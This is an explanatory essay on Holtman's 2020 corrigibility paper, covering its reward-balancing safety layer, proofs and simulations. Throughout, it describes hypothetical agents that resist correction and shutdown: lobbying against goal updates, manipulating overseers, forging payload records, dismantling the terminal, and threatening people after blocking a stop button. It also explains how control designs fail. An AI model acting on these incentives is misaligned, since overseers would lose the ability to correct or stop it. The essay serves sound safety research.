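# Koen Holtman's "Towards AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function"

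## Why an agent might resist correction, and what Holtman proposed

In *Towards AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), Koen Holtman, an independent researcher in Eindhoven, describes how to build an artificial agent whose goals people can replace while it runs. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that matches or exceeds humans at solving problems in general. Holtman's agent has an input terminal through which authorised people can upload a new goal, and a balancing term in its reward that removes much of its incentive to interfere with those people.

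In the longer version of the paper, *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (July 2020), Holtman argues for such a terminal because he expects the first goal that people write for an AGI agent to have flaws, including loopholes that let the agent score well while harming them. Programmers who find a bug in an ordinary program stop it and edit it. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues warned that a machine at least as intelligent as humans might be able to prevent this. They called an agent "corrigible" if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it, even though a rational agent has an incentive to resist by default.

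### A robot that fetches coffee

In this literature, an agent is a system that observes the state of its world and chooses actions. Holtman imagines a terminal that accepts spoken instructions such as "Fetch me some coffee" and, later, "Never again take a shortcut by driving over the cat". We can turn this into a small worked example by adding some invented numbers.

Suppose the robot can bring a cup to the study every minute if it drives over the sleeping cat, or every two minutes if it goes round. Its owner forgot about the cat and gave the robot a reward function that gives one point per cup. A reward function assigns a number to each step by comparing the world before and after it. Each minute of delay multiplies a point by a discount factor γ, here 0.9, so later points count for less. The time-discounted utility of a course of action is the sum of its discounted rewards. If the robot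 always drives over the cat, its utility is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ..., which equals 10. If it always goes round, it gets points only in even-numbered minutes, and its utility is about 4.7.

A policy assigns an action to every state, and the optimal policy has the highest expected utility, meaning utility averaged over chance. The value function V gives the expected utility of following the optimal policy from each state. The robot starts in a state with a value of 10, and under its optimal policy it runs over the cat.

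Together these parts form a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R, the factor γ, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, whatever happened earlier. The value of a state then obeys the equation

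V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, s′) + γ V(s′)],

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. For the robot this reads 10 = 1 + 0.9 × 10. In Holtman's basic model the agent knows P exactly and always finds the best action.

### Two reasons to interfere

Now the owner goes to upload a better reward function, which still gives one point per cup but takes off five for each pass over the cat. After the upload, the robot will go around the cat, and it can expect 4.7 points instead of 10. Suppose it could prevent the upload permanently by spending one minute locking the door to the study, where the terminal is. It would forgo one cup, leaving an expected 0.9 × 10 = 9 points. Since 9 is more than 4.7, the optimal policy is to lock the door.

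The robot doesn't need an instinct for self-preservation to act this way. Soares and colleagues trace this reasoning to Stephen Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that almost any intelligent agent has reason to keep its goals as they are, because it is more likely to achieve its present goals if it goes on pursuing them. An agent that maximises the wrong goal rates a switch to the right one poorly, even if it knows its makers intended the right one, because it judges the switch by its current goal. Holtman's abstract lists more severe forms of resistance than locking a door, namely deceiving, restraining and attacking people.

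The way a plain upload terminal connects to the agent creates a second incentive. Holtman splits the reward function into a container, which stays fixed for the agent's whole life, and a payload, which people can replace through the terminal. At each step, the container reward function applies the most recently uploaded payload reward function. An agent that adds up the rewards from its future payloads therefore has an incentive to get people to upload payloads that give higher rewards. If the robot could spend a minute getting its owner to upload a function worth a million points per minute, it would expect nine million points, more than it could get by making any amount of coffee. Holtman notes that the reward could even be infinite.

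Holtman rejects penalties for manipulation as the main defence, since an agent with infinite utility at stake has every reason to look for gaps in the definition of manipulation. Soares and colleagues made the same objection in 2015. They argued that a penalty for deception leads the agent to search for ways to influence its programmers that fall outside the definition, and that a design that runs such a search is bad even if the search fails. They compare the penalty to a refrigerating element added to fix a toaster that burns bread. The argument is strong against relying on penalties alone but weaker against using them as a supplement. Holtman allows that a penalty for, say, physically restraining a person on the way to the terminal may sometimes help.

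### Armstrong's indifference methods

The alternative is to adjust the agent's utility function so that the agent neither gains nor loses utility from the update. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed this idea in *Utility indifference* (2010). He imagined someone holding a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A capable AI would take control of the detonator first. Armstrong's answer was to let a chance event X trigger the explosion and then to adjust the utility of every world in which X happens. His method subtracts the average utility of the worlds that share that world's history and contain X, then adds the average utility of those that share its history but lack X. Both branches now have the same average, so the AI gains nothing by making X more or less likely. People can make this adjustment without understanding the utility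 function, which matters if it is too complicated for them to follow.

In the coffee example, the correction replaces the 4.7 that the robot expects after the upload with 10. The robot now expects 10 with or without the upload. Locking the door would bring only 9, so the robot doesn't lock it.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, carried the method over from explosions to changes of goal. When a utility function u gives way to another, v, the agent's utility becomes

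v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u),

plus a constant left over from earlier changes. The second term cancels what the agent expects to gain under the new goal, and the third pays it what it would have expected had the old goal stayed. Armstrong proved that such an agent acts purely on u before the change and purely on v after it. The intervention works on the agent's values and leaves its beliefs accurate, whereas an earlier suggestion, to make the machine believe that nobody would ever press its off button, plants a falsehood in a powerful reasoner with unpredictable results.

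Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, give the example of a robot that hands out "18 and over" wristbands at the door of a concert venue and later sells drinks at the bar to anyone wearing one. Because it earns reward for selling drinks, it gives everybody a wristband. A corrective reward, given when the robot moves from the door to the bar, cancels whatever the extra wristbands would have earned it, so the robot goes back to judging ages.

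Armstrong pointed out that indifference has drawbacks. An indifferent agent has no reason to resist its off button, but it also has no reason to protect the button and may take it apart if it needs the materials. It will give up anything that would be valuable under its next goal for the smallest gain under its current one.

### Five requirements, and a sixth

Soares and colleagues, with Armstrong as a co-author, put the method to the test on the simplest kind of correction, a shutdown button. They asked that the agent's utility function should

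1. give it reason to shut down when someone presses the button;
2. give it no reason to prevent the press;
3. give it no reason to press the button itself or to bring the press about;
4. give it reason to build sub-agents and successors only if those obey shutdown commands too;
5. otherwise have it pursue its normal goal.

Giving an agent a fixed reward for shutting down does not work. If the reward is too low, the agent tries to stop people from pressing the shutdown button, and if it is too high, the agent tries to get them to press it, perhaps by deliberately doing harm to alarm its programmers. A correction like Armstrong's removes this simple manipulation, but Soares and colleagues found two other faults in the version they examined.

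One concerns the fourth requirement. An agent that writes control software for heavy machinery will not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery obey a stop command. No matter how badly machinery that keeps running scores under the shutdown goal, the correction compensates the agent for that loss in advance.

The other fault is that the agent can gain by arranging for the button to be pressed when things go badly. Suppose the normal goal gives a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that just watches the toss expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The correction gives a shut-down agent the utility it would expect if nobody had pressed the button, and with the arm in place, no press means heads. The agent therefore expects 10 whichever way the coin lands, so it builds the arm. Soares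 and colleagues thought that some other form of counterfactual reasoning might repair this fault, but they saw no clear way round the first and concluded that the problem was wide open. Nayebi (2026) restated all five requirements from their list in a workshop paper that January.

Holtman's first answer was *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019, revised April 2020), which claims to meet all five requirements. It bases the compensation on the actual state of the world when someone presses the button. If the coin already shows tails, carrying on is worth nothing, so the compensation is zero and the agent gains nothing from the arm. On the fourth requirement, Holtman blames part of the 2015 failure on a modelling choice. Soares and colleagues had placed the utility function outside the simulated world, where nothing could alter it, so their agent had no reason to protect it. When Holtman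 put the reward function inside the world, the agent acquired an incentive to preserve it, including the part that governs shutdown. Holtman also added a sixth requirement, that the agent should maintain the sensors and actuators it will need for a minimally successful shutdown.

Holtman's claim to have met the fourth requirement depends on a plausible but unproven assumption. Holtman describes a sub-agent that makes only petrol engines, in a factory whose shutdown goal penalises only finished petrol cars. The main agent's reward function gives it no incentive to build a stop function into that sub-agent. Holtman therefore assumes that advanced agents will usually want to keep control of what they build, since they cannot be sure which sub-goals they will pursue later. The proofs also exclude worlds with sufficiently strong hostile forces. In one simulation, a magical cat offers the agent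 six extra cars to delete its own correction function, and the agent accepts. In the 2020 revision, Holtman also acknowledges that an agent can satisfy all six requirements and still be less corrigible than people would like.

### What the 2020 paper adds

The 2019 design had one button and two goals, both written before the agent started. The 2020 design lets people upload a new payload reward function as often as they find something to fix. A stop button becomes a special case in which people upload a goal that makes the agent switch itself off. Armstrong's 2015 formula already covered a sequence of goals, so the main novelty is a fully specified design for replacing goals repeatedly. Holtman also recast the method as a Markov decision process so that readers trained in machine learning could follow it. The simpler mathematics of the 2020 papers leaves out how an agent preserves its own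 reward function, which the 2019 paper treated mathematically.

The conference version appeared at AGI-20, the thirteenth conference on artificial general intelligence. According to AGI-20's *Venue* page (2020), the organisers held the meeting online on 22–26 June 2020 and provisionally postponed the physical gathering in St Petersburg to 16–19 September, the dates given in the proceedings. AGI-20's *Schedule* (2020) lists Holtman in the poster session of 25 June. Springer published the paper in volume 12177 of Lecture Notes in Computer Science, pages 205–215. Goertzel, Panov and colleagues edited the refereed volume, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), which contains 38 of the 60 papers submitted.

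The conference paper contains the design, two simulated toy worlds and a causal diagram of the agent. It states two safety properties without proving them. The longer version of July 2020 reprints this material as Part 1. Part 2 adds the proofs, an analysis of the side effects of indifference, a version of the agent that learns, and a discussion of how to physically build such an agent.

The terminal, the container reward function and its balancing term together form what Holtman calls a safety layer. The idea comes from the engineering of physical systems, where designers combine protections that fail for different reasons, so that one may still work when another fails. The layer should make the agent safer, but Holtman does not claim that it removes every danger of human fallibility. It helps only people who can still use the terminal, and Holtman warns that, depending on the loophole,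 they may not survive the loophole's discovery. Holtman therefore concludes in the 2019 paper that even with a corrigible agent, it remains important to make the first goal as safe as possible.

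## How the safety layer works and what is proved about it

To compensate the agent for a change of goal, the container reward function must use both the new payload reward function and the one it replaces. A Markov decision process stores no record of earlier steps, so Holtman includes the previous signal from the terminal in the world state. Each state has three parts, written as ipx. The i is the signal that the terminal is sending to the agent's compute core, the hardware and software that run its reasoning, and it defines the current payload reward function. The p is the same signal one step earlier. The x is everything else in the world, including people's states of mind and the terminal as a physical object.

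The terminal has to keep p up to date. Condition C1 expresses this as a limit on what can happen next:

P(i′p′x′ | ipx, a) > 0 only if p′ = i.

Whatever action a the agent takes, p in the next state is the payload of the present state. Holtman assumes this holds as long as the terminal is not broken or damaged.

### The container reward

The container reward then fits on one line, where "sl" stands for safety layer:

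R_sl(ipx, i′p′x′) = i(x, x′) + V_p(ipx) − V_i(ipx).

The term i(x, x′) is the ordinary reward, which the current payload computes by comparing the world before and after the step. Its only inputs are x and x′, so a payload cannot directly reward the agent for receiving a particular signal.

The other two terms form the balancing term. V_p(ipx) is the utility an agent could expect from the present state onwards if it maximised the old payload for ever, and V_i(ipx) is the same quantity for the new payload. When nobody has uploaded anything, i and p are the same function, so the two values cancel and only the ordinary reward remains. Just after an upload they differ, and the agent receives the difference once. One step later p equals i, and the balancing term is zero again.

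As in Armstrong's formula, the positive half makes up for the loss of the old goal, and the negative half cancels the utility the agent expects from the new one.

Designers could try to balance the two goals by hand instead. In one of Holtman's 2019 simulations, an agent that could lobby people about when to press a stop button did not do so if each electric car built after the press was worth exactly 2 points. At 1.5 points it lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one. But the designers would have to find the right value before switching the agent on. If people set it only when they press the button, the agent has a reason to lobby them about the value. Holtman credits Armstrong with the solution of having the agent calculate the compensation itself when the change happens.

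### A worked sum

This illustration leaves out discounting. An agent runs for 25 steps. Its old goal is worth 20 points a step, and after step 6 people upload a new goal worth 10 points a step. The agent can give up 2 points to delay the upload by one step. The baseline agent has the same terminal but no balancing term.

| Agent | Under the old goal | Under the new goal | Balancing term | Total |
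|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no delay | 6 × 20 = 120 | 19 × 10 = 190 | none | 310 |
| Baseline, delay | 7 × 20 − 2 = 138 | 18 × 10 = 180 | none | 318 |
| With layer, no delay | 120 | 190 | 19 × 20 − 19 × 10 = 190 | 500 |
| With layer, delay | 138 | 180 | 18 × 20 − 18 × 10 = 180 | 498 |

The baseline agent delays because it gains 8 points by doing so. The agent with the layer gives up 2 points and gets nothing in return. Its total of 500 is what the old goal would have earned over all 25 steps, and the total is the same if the upload comes after step 3 or never comes.

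The balancing term also offsets gains. Suppose the agent could talk people into uploading a goal worth 1,000 points per step. The new goal would bring in 19,000 points, but the balancing term would be 380 − 19,000 = −18,620, and the total would again be 500.

### Safety property S1

With π standing for a policy, property S1 is the equation

π_sl(ipx) = π_i(ipx) in every state, if C1 holds.

The agent with the safety layer always takes the same action as an agent that would pursue the current payload forever. It therefore pursues the old goal fully until the upload, then switches fully to the new one.

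Holtman proves this first for agents that run for a limited number of steps. Let V_sl[n] be the utility that the agent with the layer expects when n steps remain, and let V_p[n] and V_i[n] be the corresponding values for agents that maximise the old or the new payload throughout. The proof rests on the identity

V_sl[n](ipx) = V_p[n](ipx).

With no steps left, both sides are zero. Now suppose that the identity holds for n steps. With n + 1 steps left, the value of the agent with the layer is

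V_sl[n+1](ipx) = max over a of Σ P(i′p′x′ | ipx, a) · [i(x, x′) + V_p[n+1](ipx) − V_i[n+1](ipx) + γ V_sl[n](i′p′x′)].

By the supposition, V_sl[n](i′p′x′) is the value of the next state under p′, the payload that the next state records as the previous one. C1 guarantees that this payload is i, so V_i[n](i′p′x′) can replace V_sl[n](i′p′x′). The balancing term depends only on the present state, so it is the same for every action and outcome. It therefore doesn't affect which action is best and can be moved outside the maximum. The remaining maximum is V_i[n+1](ipx) by definition, and it cancels the V_i[n+1](ipx) that the balancing term subtracts. This leaves V_p[n+1](ipx), so the identity also holds for n + 1 steps. The same substitution shows that the best action is the one an agent maximising i would choose, provided both agents break ties by the same rule.

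Under this identity, the agent acts on the new payload, but its expected utility stays at the level it had under the old one. In the example, the agent expects 19 × 20 = 380 points just after the upload. Of these, 190 come from pursuing the new goal and 190 from the balancing term.

For an agent with no fixed end, Holtman lets n grow without limit. The infinite sums have to converge, which they do if γ is below 1 and all rewards stay within some finite bound B. Every value then lies between −B/(1 − γ) and B/(1 − γ), so the container reward is bounded too. A payload with infinite reward, the extreme case of the manipulation problem, would make the balancing term subtract infinity from a finite number, leaving the sum of ordinary reward and compensation undefined, so someone has to make sure that the terminal accepts only bounded payloads.

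The printed proof mistakenly gives the limit here as V_sl = V_i, although the induction has just established V_sl = V_p. S1 still follows from the correct identity by the same steps.

C1 matters more than it seems to, because it rules out by assumption any action that would let the agent forge its recorded payload function. The agent values each future state by the payload function recorded there as p′. If it could forge that record to show a function worth a million points a step, it would expect to collect compensation for losing a goal it never had, and would again have an incentive to tamper.

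Under that assumption, the result holds for any set of states and actions and any transition probabilities, however capable the agent. Informally, the agent plans as if its payload will never change, which Holtman calls bureaucratic blindness. In the 2019 paper, he warns against reading such summaries too literally. The agent plans this way without believing that its payload is fixed. Its calculations may include an exact prediction of when people will change it, and in some corner cases that prediction affects what the agent does.

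### Safety property S2

Property S2 is about control of the terminal. Holtman first puts it in words: the agent is indifferent to who or what controls the future signals. To prove this, he needs a mathematical version, and he gets one by comparing two worlds that differ only in how the next signal comes about. He splits the transition probability into two factors:

P(i′p′x′ | ipx, a) = P_I(i′ | ipx, a) · P_X(x′ | ipx, a) if p′ = i, and 0 otherwise.

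P_I gives the probability of each possible next payload, and P_X gives the probability of each possible next state of everything else. The two worlds have the same P_X but different versions of P_I. For example, the owner might upload a payload whenever she notices a fault in one world, while a burglar uploads it in the other. P_I may also depend on the agent's action, so the agent could pick its own next payload in one of the worlds. S2 holds if, for every such pair of worlds, the agent takes the same action in the same state.

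An agent that behaves the same way whether or not it could choose its next payload uses no resources to gain that power. It also uses none to keep the burglar out, unless the current payload rewards it for doing so.

The proof needs a second condition, C2, which must hold for any payloads i₁, p₁, i₂ and p₂:

P_X(x′ | i₁p₁x, a) = P_X(x′ | i₂p₂x, a).

If someone swapped the signals inside the compute core and changed nothing else, the swap would affect the rest of the world only through the agent's actions.

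Given S1, Holtman can replace the agent in each world with one that maximises the current payload for ever. He then shows, again by induction on the remaining steps, that the value of this simpler agent depends on x alone. With no steps left, the value is zero everywhere. The equation for n + 1 steps sums over all possible next payloads. Each of them leads to the same value, so their probabilities sum to 1 and P_I disappears. C2 ensures that the signals do not re-enter through P_X. Only the current payload, x and P_X remain, and they are the same in both worlds, so the best action is also the same.

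Holtman interprets i and p in C2 as the digital copies of the signals that the compute core is processing. Under C2, nothing outside the core should be able to read these copies directly. A probe that picks them up from the core would violate C2, but a sensor on the terminal would not, even if its readings always matched the core's contents.

In the 2019 paper, Holtman could not complete a proof without a condition similar to this shielding, so he asked what an agent might do in a world that broke the condition. He found that it could build a machine that reads the reward function in the agent's core and sabotages production whenever it finds the plain post-update goal there. The real agent's core holds the full container function, so the machine never sabotages that agent's production. But to compute the negative half of the balancing term, the agent imagines a future in which its core holds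 the plain goal, and in that future production collapses. The agent then subtracts too little. In the worked sum, if production in the imagined future fell to zero, the subtracted value would drop from 190 to 0 and the total would rise from 500 to 690. In Holtman's simulations, the agent built the machine and then lobbied for an earlier update.

Holtman considered shielding the core and surrounding it with noise generators, but was not satisfied with this because an agent with a faulty understanding of physics might build a detector that could never work and still calculate that the sabotage would benefit it. He had a better remedy, which was to redesign the balancing term so that the core holds the same function in the imagined futures as in reality. A detector would then have no difference to detect, so that version of the 2019 agent does not need the shielding condition.

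Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects more broadly that a cancelling term like Holtman's requires a state space that leaves out the agent or the signals. Holtman's states do contain the signals, as i and p, but the machinery that reasons about them stays outside the modelled world, and C2 isolates the signals from the rest of that world. The objection is therefore at least partly right, and it bears on how much such proofs can establish about a real machine.

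S2 is attractive in practice because it doesn't require a sensor that reliably detects when an agent is manipulating people, which Holtman thinks nobody can build. S1 doesn't require one either, since both properties describe how the agent chooses its actions without referring to particular harms in the world. For the same reason, neither property rules out every kind of manipulation. People's minds are part of x, and an agent may still have a residual incentive to influence people if what they do affects its current goal.

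### The same behaviour without a balancing term

If the agent always acts like one that will keep its present payload forever, as in S1, designers could take a shortcut and have it plan on that assumption. In the long 2020 paper, Holtman already mentioned a learning agent that predicts that the terminal's signal will stay as it is, and stated without proof that it would behave the same way.

Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) turned this idea into a general method. At each step, the agent builds a model of its world, works out the best action in that model, and performs the same action in reality. Normally the model should be as accurate as possible, but in counterfactual planning the designers deliberately make it wrong in a chosen respect.

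Holtman illustrates this with an agent whose payload counts new paperclips. The agent can either make 10 paperclips or use the terminal to upload a function that returns 10^10000 at every step. Suppose first that its model is accurate, so that each future reward comes from the payload in place at that time. Making paperclips then earns 10 points now and at most 10 in the next step, while uploading earns nothing now but 10^10000 in the next step, so the agent uploads. If people were blocking the upload, it would start a fight with them even if its chance of winning were only 1 per cent.

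In the altered model, the current payload scores all future steps, and later signals have no effect on reward. If the agent uploads the enormous function, it still makes 10 fewer paperclips in the first step but no longer gains anything in the second, so it makes paperclips instead.

The 2021 paper also gives a test for indifference. An agent is indifferent to later signals if replacing them in the model with anything at all never changes its expected utility. Holtman draws these models as diagrams in which arrows show what influences what, so the test amounts to checking that no chain of arrows runs from an action through a later signal to a reward. A reader can check this by eye, whereas the proof for the balancing term takes two inductions. According to Holtman, the new agent's compute core behaves exactly as the old one's did, and the older construction is just harder to understand.

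If so, the balancing term is not essential to the agent's behaviour, but it allows that behaviour to be described as the pursuit of a single fixed reward function. This helps in asking whether an agent that understands itself would try to protect that function. Holtman relies on his 2019 results for the claim that such an agent can be built to preserve the container and leave the payload open to change.

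Holtman, writing about a related agent with a stop button, answers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent planner would notice it could get more reward by getting round the restriction. He argues that only the agent inside the planning model has the paperclip goal. The real agent carries out the action that the model yields, and if we want to call it a maximiser, we can give it a reward function that awards one point for doing so. This answer works for a machine that follows its specification. It also shows that calling an agent "rational" does little to narrow down its behaviour, since any behaviour is rational under some reward function.

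### The terminal as a source of spare parts

Both designs make the agent indifferent to the signal, but not to the terminal. The signal is i, while the casing, wiring and circuit boards are part of x, which the payload scores. The danger that Armstrong saw for off buttons therefore remains. An agent devoted to paperclips may take the terminal apart to repair a broken sensor or to make paperclips from the scrap metal. Dismantling the terminal may also invalidate C1, and with it the proof of S1.

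In a simulation in the 2019 paper, a 1 per cent change in output was enough to determine whether the agent interfered with its stop button. Holtman let the agent press or disable the button, and varied how many cars it could build in the same step. The agent left the button alone if either action reduced output by 1 per cent, and pressed or disabled it if output rose by 1 per cent. If output stayed the same, the agent was indifferent between interfering and carrying on.

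The remedy is to make interfering with the terminal use more resources than it yields. In the 2021 paper, Holtman proposes placing the terminal far from the paperclip factory and keeping a steady supply of spare parts and scrap closer to the factory. The agent learns its model from observation, so this arrangement also has to be clear enough for the agent to learn correctly.

Holtman suggested in 2019 that the stop button could rely on a remote operations centre that regularly sends the agent a signed message permitting it to continue with its present goal. If the messages stop, the agent treats this as a press of the button. To disable the button, the agent would have to forge the signature by breaking the encryption or stealing the centre's key, and people can make both very difficult. Holtman also proposes that the reward function penalise the agent when any object enters a safety zone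 around the compute core and the message receiver, although the agent might find loopholes in the zone's definition.

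## What the car-factory simulations show

S1 and S2 describe how the agent chooses its actions, but not how those actions would affect the people around it. To explore this, Holtman put the agent in charge of a simulated car factory. In the simplest version of the simulation, the safety layer stops the agent from manipulating people. When people can attack the factory, some manipulation returns, although S1 and S2 still hold.

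The simulator comes from the 2019 paper. Holtman gave the agent perfect knowledge of its world by letting it run a copy of the program that simulates that world. He calls the agent superintelligent in the narrow sense that no other agent could collect more utility there. The agent does not learn, unlike those in the AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 collection of small test worlds where programs learn by trial and error, often badly. If Holtman's agent misbehaves, poor learning can't be the cause, so the fault must lie in the goal it was given or in how that goal fits the world.

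### Lobbying against an update

The factory runs for 25 steps. Its first payload gives 2 points for a petrol car and 1 for an electric car. Later the people become worried about global warming and upload a payload that subtracts 2 points for each petrol car and still gives 1 for an electric car. At each step the agent has three options.

| Action | Points under the petrol payload | Points under the electric payload |
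|---|---|---|
| Build 10 petrol cars | 20 | −20 |
| Build 10 electric cars | 10 | 10 |
| Build 9 petrol cars and lobby | 18 | −18 |

If the agent doesn't lobby, the people upload the electric payload just after step 6. Each step the agent spends lobbying delays the upload by L steps, so at L = 0.5 it has to lobby for two steps to delay the upload by one. Holtman explains that L, the "lobbying power", represents the agent's intelligence, the loopholes that remain in any rules against lobbying, and how well people and their institutions resist it.

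The baseline agent lobbies at every positive value of L that Holtman lists, from 0.2 to 5. The worked sum in the previous section, which describes this factory at L = 1, shows why the agent gains from delay. At L = 2 and L = 5, the people never upload the electric payload. The agent with the safety layer doesn't lobby at any value of L. It builds petrol cars until the upload and electric cars afterwards.

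Holtman chose the two payloads so that the baseline agent would gain from delay, and the other agent's good behaviour already follows from S1. The simulation therefore illustrates the proof but adds little to it.

In a variation, the people change their minds and upload the petrol payload again, which makes runaway warming more likely. The agent does nothing to stop them and goes back to making petrol cars. Holtman intends this result. The layer makes the agent safer and leaves people in control, even when they use that control badly.

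### An attack that never comes

Holtman then also lets the people attack the factory. If they upload the electric payload and the factory keeps making petrol cars, they try the terminal again, conclude that something is broken, and attack. This permanently disables the petrol machinery but not the electric machinery. The attack normally comes after three steps of unwanted petrol production, and the agent can lobby to delay it too.

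The agent with the safety layer never provokes this attack, because it switches to electric cars as soon as the people ask. Yet it now lobbies to postpone the upload at values of L from 0.4 to 0.8, but not at 0.3 and below or at 1 and above.

This happens because the balancing term includes the utility the agent could expect if it kept pursuing the old payload. Holtman describes this as simulating a virtual future in which the agent ignores the terminal and goes on building petrol cars. In that future, the upload starts a countdown to the attack, after which the factory can earn only 10 points a step instead of 20, so delaying the upload delays the attack. Because of S1, the real agent follows the same plan until the upload and then drops it, which means it has manipulated people to delay an attack they were never going to make.

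A rough calculation reproduces both ends of the range, using the discount factor of 0.9 from the 2019 simulations and ignoring the rounding of delays to whole steps. If the agent lobbies in the last step before the upload, it loses 2 points immediately and gains L more steps of petrol production, worth 10L points. But it collects those points only at the end of the countdown, at least four steps later, when each point is worth at most 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. At L = 0.3, the agent would give up 2 points to gain at most 1.97. At L = 0.4, it would gain between 2.1 and 2.6 points, depending on how far it can stretch the countdown, so lobbying is worthwhile.

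At high values of L, the agent can easily extend the countdown. In the virtual future, it can lobby during the three steps after the upload, then during the steps it has gained, and so on. This gives it 3 + 3L + 3L² + ... steps, or 3/(1 − L) if L is below 1. At L = 0.8 it gets 15 steps, fewer than the 19 that remain after step 6, so delaying the upload still helps. At L = 1, each step of lobbying adds another full step, and the agent can hold off the attack until the end of the run. It no longer needs to lobby in advance, and because of discounting, it loses less utility by lobbying later, so all its lobbying takes place in the virtual future, where it affects nobody.

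Holtman finds it encouraging that the residual incentive disappears as the agent becomes more powerful. But this result depends on people being as easy to influence after the upload as before. People who have watched a machine ignore their instructions might well stop listening to it. Lobbying beforehand would then be the only way to delay the attack, and by the same calculation the agent would also lobby at L = 1 and above.

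In the 2021 paper, Holtman later suggested making some agents less willing to start a fight by editing their planning model so that the people in it have powerful weapons or allies that real people lack. But he warned that this could make matters worse for an agent with an input terminal. In the attack world, the more damage the imagined people can do after the agent ignores an upload, the more the agent gains by delaying the upload. He thought it would be easier to combine the terminal with the opposite edit, which hides some of the people's real weapons from the agent.

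### Indifferent to the signal, but not to its causes

None of this lobbying violates S2, which covers only the signal that reaches the compute core. The people's decision to use the terminal and the attack that may follow are both part of the rest of the world. Because the agent cares about the attack, it also cares about the decision.

Holtman acknowledges that such an agent is less corrigible than we would like, even though it provably meets all the 2015 requirements. In its ordinary sense, the second requirement is that the agent should have no reason to prevent the correction. This agent has a reason to delay the correction, so the formal version of the requirement must be narrower than its ordinary meaning.

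One simulated world is enough to refute the claim that S1 and S2 rule out manipulation, but it doesn't show how often a real agent would be in such a position. Holtman invented the attack, the three-step countdown and what the agent gives up to lobby, and changing any of them would shift the range in which the agent lobbies. He says only that it is unclear whether anyone can fully suppress the residual incentive in all real cases. He accepts this limit mainly because he sees no way to measure manipulation directly.

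On the online forum where Holtman announced the paper, a commenter raised the same problem as a worry about what the agent learns from its training data. Suppose a robot plans as if the terminal does nothing, but can predict that people who have just used the terminal will notice that nothing has changed and will try to fix the robot. It then has an incentive to avoid situations in which anyone uses the terminal. Holtman replied that this was the residual incentive from the attack world, and that machine learning is not the source, because an agent with nothing left to learn has it too. He suspected that a better balancing term would have to use special features that designers add to the agent's surroundings.

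By 2021, Holtman was calling such cases indirect incentives. An agent has a direct incentive to control its stop button or terminal if the button or signal itself affects its planned rewards, and indifference methods deal with that. An indirect incentive arises through something else that the agent's goal depends on. In his example, an agent that makes paperclips considers threatening to kill people unless they help it make more. The threat is more likely to work if the agent first blocks access to its stop button, so it has a reason to block the button even though being stopped plays no part in its planning. This reason disappears if the agent predicts that its overseers will always reach the button first. If it expects a good chance of getting there before them, blocking the button may become part of its best plan.

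Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, found a similar gap in a proposal by Carey and colleagues for a system that recommends posts to readers. The system chooses posts by predicting what a reader would have clicked on if the posts had not changed the reader's opinions, so it gains nothing by changing them. Armstrong and Gorman objected that when opinions are correlated with something else that affects the system's reward, the system may still learn to behave as if it were manipulating opinions on purpose. In the discussion that followed, one of the proposal's authors agreed that a system with no incentive to control something may still influence it as a side effect. Holtman added that he had settled on writing that indifference "suppresses" an incentive rather than removes it.

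### Blind to the next goal

The agent also wastes resources because it plans for a future that won't happen. In a third version of the factory, Holtman lets the agent halt production for one step to build more petrol machinery, which raises its output from 10 petrol cars a step to 16. The agent loses 20 points by investing and gains 12 more at each later step, so it recovers the loss in two steps even with discounting. It can invest only once, at a step that Holtman varies from 3 to 8.

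A baseline agent with L = 0.2 invests if the opportunity comes by step 5, early enough to recover the cost before the upload. The agent with the safety layer also invests if the opportunity comes at step 6, even though the people upload the electric payload immediately afterwards and the agent never uses the new machinery.

The worked sum, which left out discounting, shows how the balancing term causes this waste. Without the investment, the agent's total was 500. If it invests at step 6, it earns only 100 points before the upload instead of 120. But the old payload would now have earned 32 points a step for the remaining 19 steps, or 608 in all, instead of 380. The balancing term compensates the agent for this larger loss, so its total rises to 708, which includes full credit for petrol cars that nobody will ever build.

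The agent also turns down investments that would help it later, because it judges them by its present goal. In a 2019 simulation, Holtman offered it better electric machinery at step 3. The agent refused an improvement from 10 electric cars a step to 20, even though it would be building electric cars from step 7 onwards. It accepted an improvement to 25, because 25 electric cars score higher than 10 petrol cars even under its present goal.

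Holtman writes that "if anything can be perfectly computerized, it should be bureaucratic blindness," and explains this blindness by comparing the agent to a well-run government agency that subsidizes solar panels. The civil servants may know that the government is about to end the scheme, and even that the grants have failed to achieve their purpose, but they process applications under the current rules until the policy changes. Companies do something similar when a project team declares the risk of cancellation out of scope. The team then has no reason to spend its budget lobbying senior managers to keep the project alive, so those managers stay in control.

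The comparison is a good argument that this kind of blindness can be useful, but it makes the agent look better than it is. Most civil servants would hesitate to order new equipment on the last day of a scheme, and someone above them could refuse to pay for it. Holtman says that the agent is in some ways too perfectly blind.

Designers could partly fix this by compensating the agent for slightly less than its full loss, so that it keeps some interest in what happens after the update. Holtman tried this in 2019 with an agent that could build a second petrol assembly line run by a sub-agent. The agent could build the sub-agent with or without a stop function, at the same cost. With full compensation, it was indifferent between the two. With nine-tenths of the compensation, it chose the sub-agent that it could stop, but it also started to lobby a little. Any concern for the next goal gives the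 agent some reason to influence when that goal arrives, so making the agent less indifferent also weakens the protection against lobbying.

### Paying the agent to stay flexible

Holtman prefers to keep the full compensation and change the payload. He shows how in a fourth version of the factory, where the electric machinery breaks beyond repair at step 10 unless the agent stops production at step 3 to service it. A baseline agent with L = 0.2 does the maintenance because it expects to need the machinery. The agent with the safety layer skips it. After the upload, this agent builds electric cars until the machinery breaks a few steps later, then stands idle for the rest of the run because it would now lose points for building petrol cars.

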